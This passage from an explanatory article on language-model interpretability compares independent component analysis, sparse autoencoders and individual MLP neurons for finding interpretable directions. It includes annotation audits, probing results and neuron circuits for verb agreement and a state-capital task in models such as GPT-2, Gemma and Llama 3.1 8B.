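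Annotators examined 150 randomly chosen directions and could describe 142 of them, 127 with high confidence. They tested the descriptions by editing inputs. One GPT-2 direction had a value of −22.4 on "after" in a sentence about playing after homework, and replacing "after" with "when" changed the value to −1.0. A second expert checked the 127 confident descriptions with new sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This expert saw the original descriptions first, which may have made agreement more likely. Liu and Han did not audit autoencoder atoms in the same way, so the results don't show which method finds more interpretable directions.

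On sparse probing, independent component analysis (ICA) performed about as well as publicly available autoencoders and better than principal component analysis on all three models. When the researchers removed only a few directions, ICA was also better than the autoencoders at disabling one classifier without harming others. As they removed more, the autoencoders matched ICA and sometimes outperformed it.

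ICA's success with at most d directions is consistent with superposition. The probing tests involve a few broad concepts, such as professions and languages, and 2,304 directions are probably enough to cover these even if the layer represents many more features. An overcomplete dictionary should do better on rare and specific features, but the tests include few of these.

ICA and autoencoders find partly overlapping sets of directions. For most ICA directions, the closest autoencoder atom was moderately similar to it. In a sample from Gemma, the lowest cosine similarity was 0.09, the middle was 0.43 and the highest was 0.73. Chance would give about 0.09 with about 16,000 atoms to choose from. In the middle and high examples, the matching atom was also active on the text that most strongly activated the ICA direction. Agreement between methods with such different objectives is better evidence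 that a direction reflects something in the activations than agreement between two runs of the same method.

Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first step that takes little computing power, followed by a larger dictionary where more detail is needed. For comparison, they report that Google's set of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

### Neurons as the alternative

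The option that takes the least compute is to use the network's own neurons. As the first section described, Aryaman Arora and colleagues (not the Arora of the word-embedding work) found in 2026 that neurons can describe a model's computations about as sparsely as learned features can. They also explained why earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders.

The researchers looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. One task was to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They replaced the activity of every unit outside the circuit with its average and checked whether the preference for the right verb remained. They then did the same to the units inside the circuit, which should remove the preference.

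An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, then mixes the results to form its output. Earlier studies had treated the coordinates of this output as the neurons, although individual coordinates have no special status after the mixing. Using the neurons before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on both checks.

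The second task was to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

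These results are compatible with Templeton and colleagues' finding that random neurons are hard to interpret. The neurons that matter for one task can be interpretable even if most neurons are not, and the 23 neurons in the Dallas example were chosen partly for their clear descriptions. A neuron may also have a clear role in one task and an unrelated role in another. That would not affect a circuit for a single task, but it would be a problem for anyone who wants one description of the neuron that holds for every input.

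Neurons account for everything an MLP layer computes, whereas a dictionary leaves a reconstruction error that has no description and can affect the output. However, neurons offer no direct way to interpret the residual stream. Even within MLP layers, circuits of neurons remain too large for a person to understand easily, and Aryaman Arora and colleagues say that researchers still need a principled way to group the neurons.
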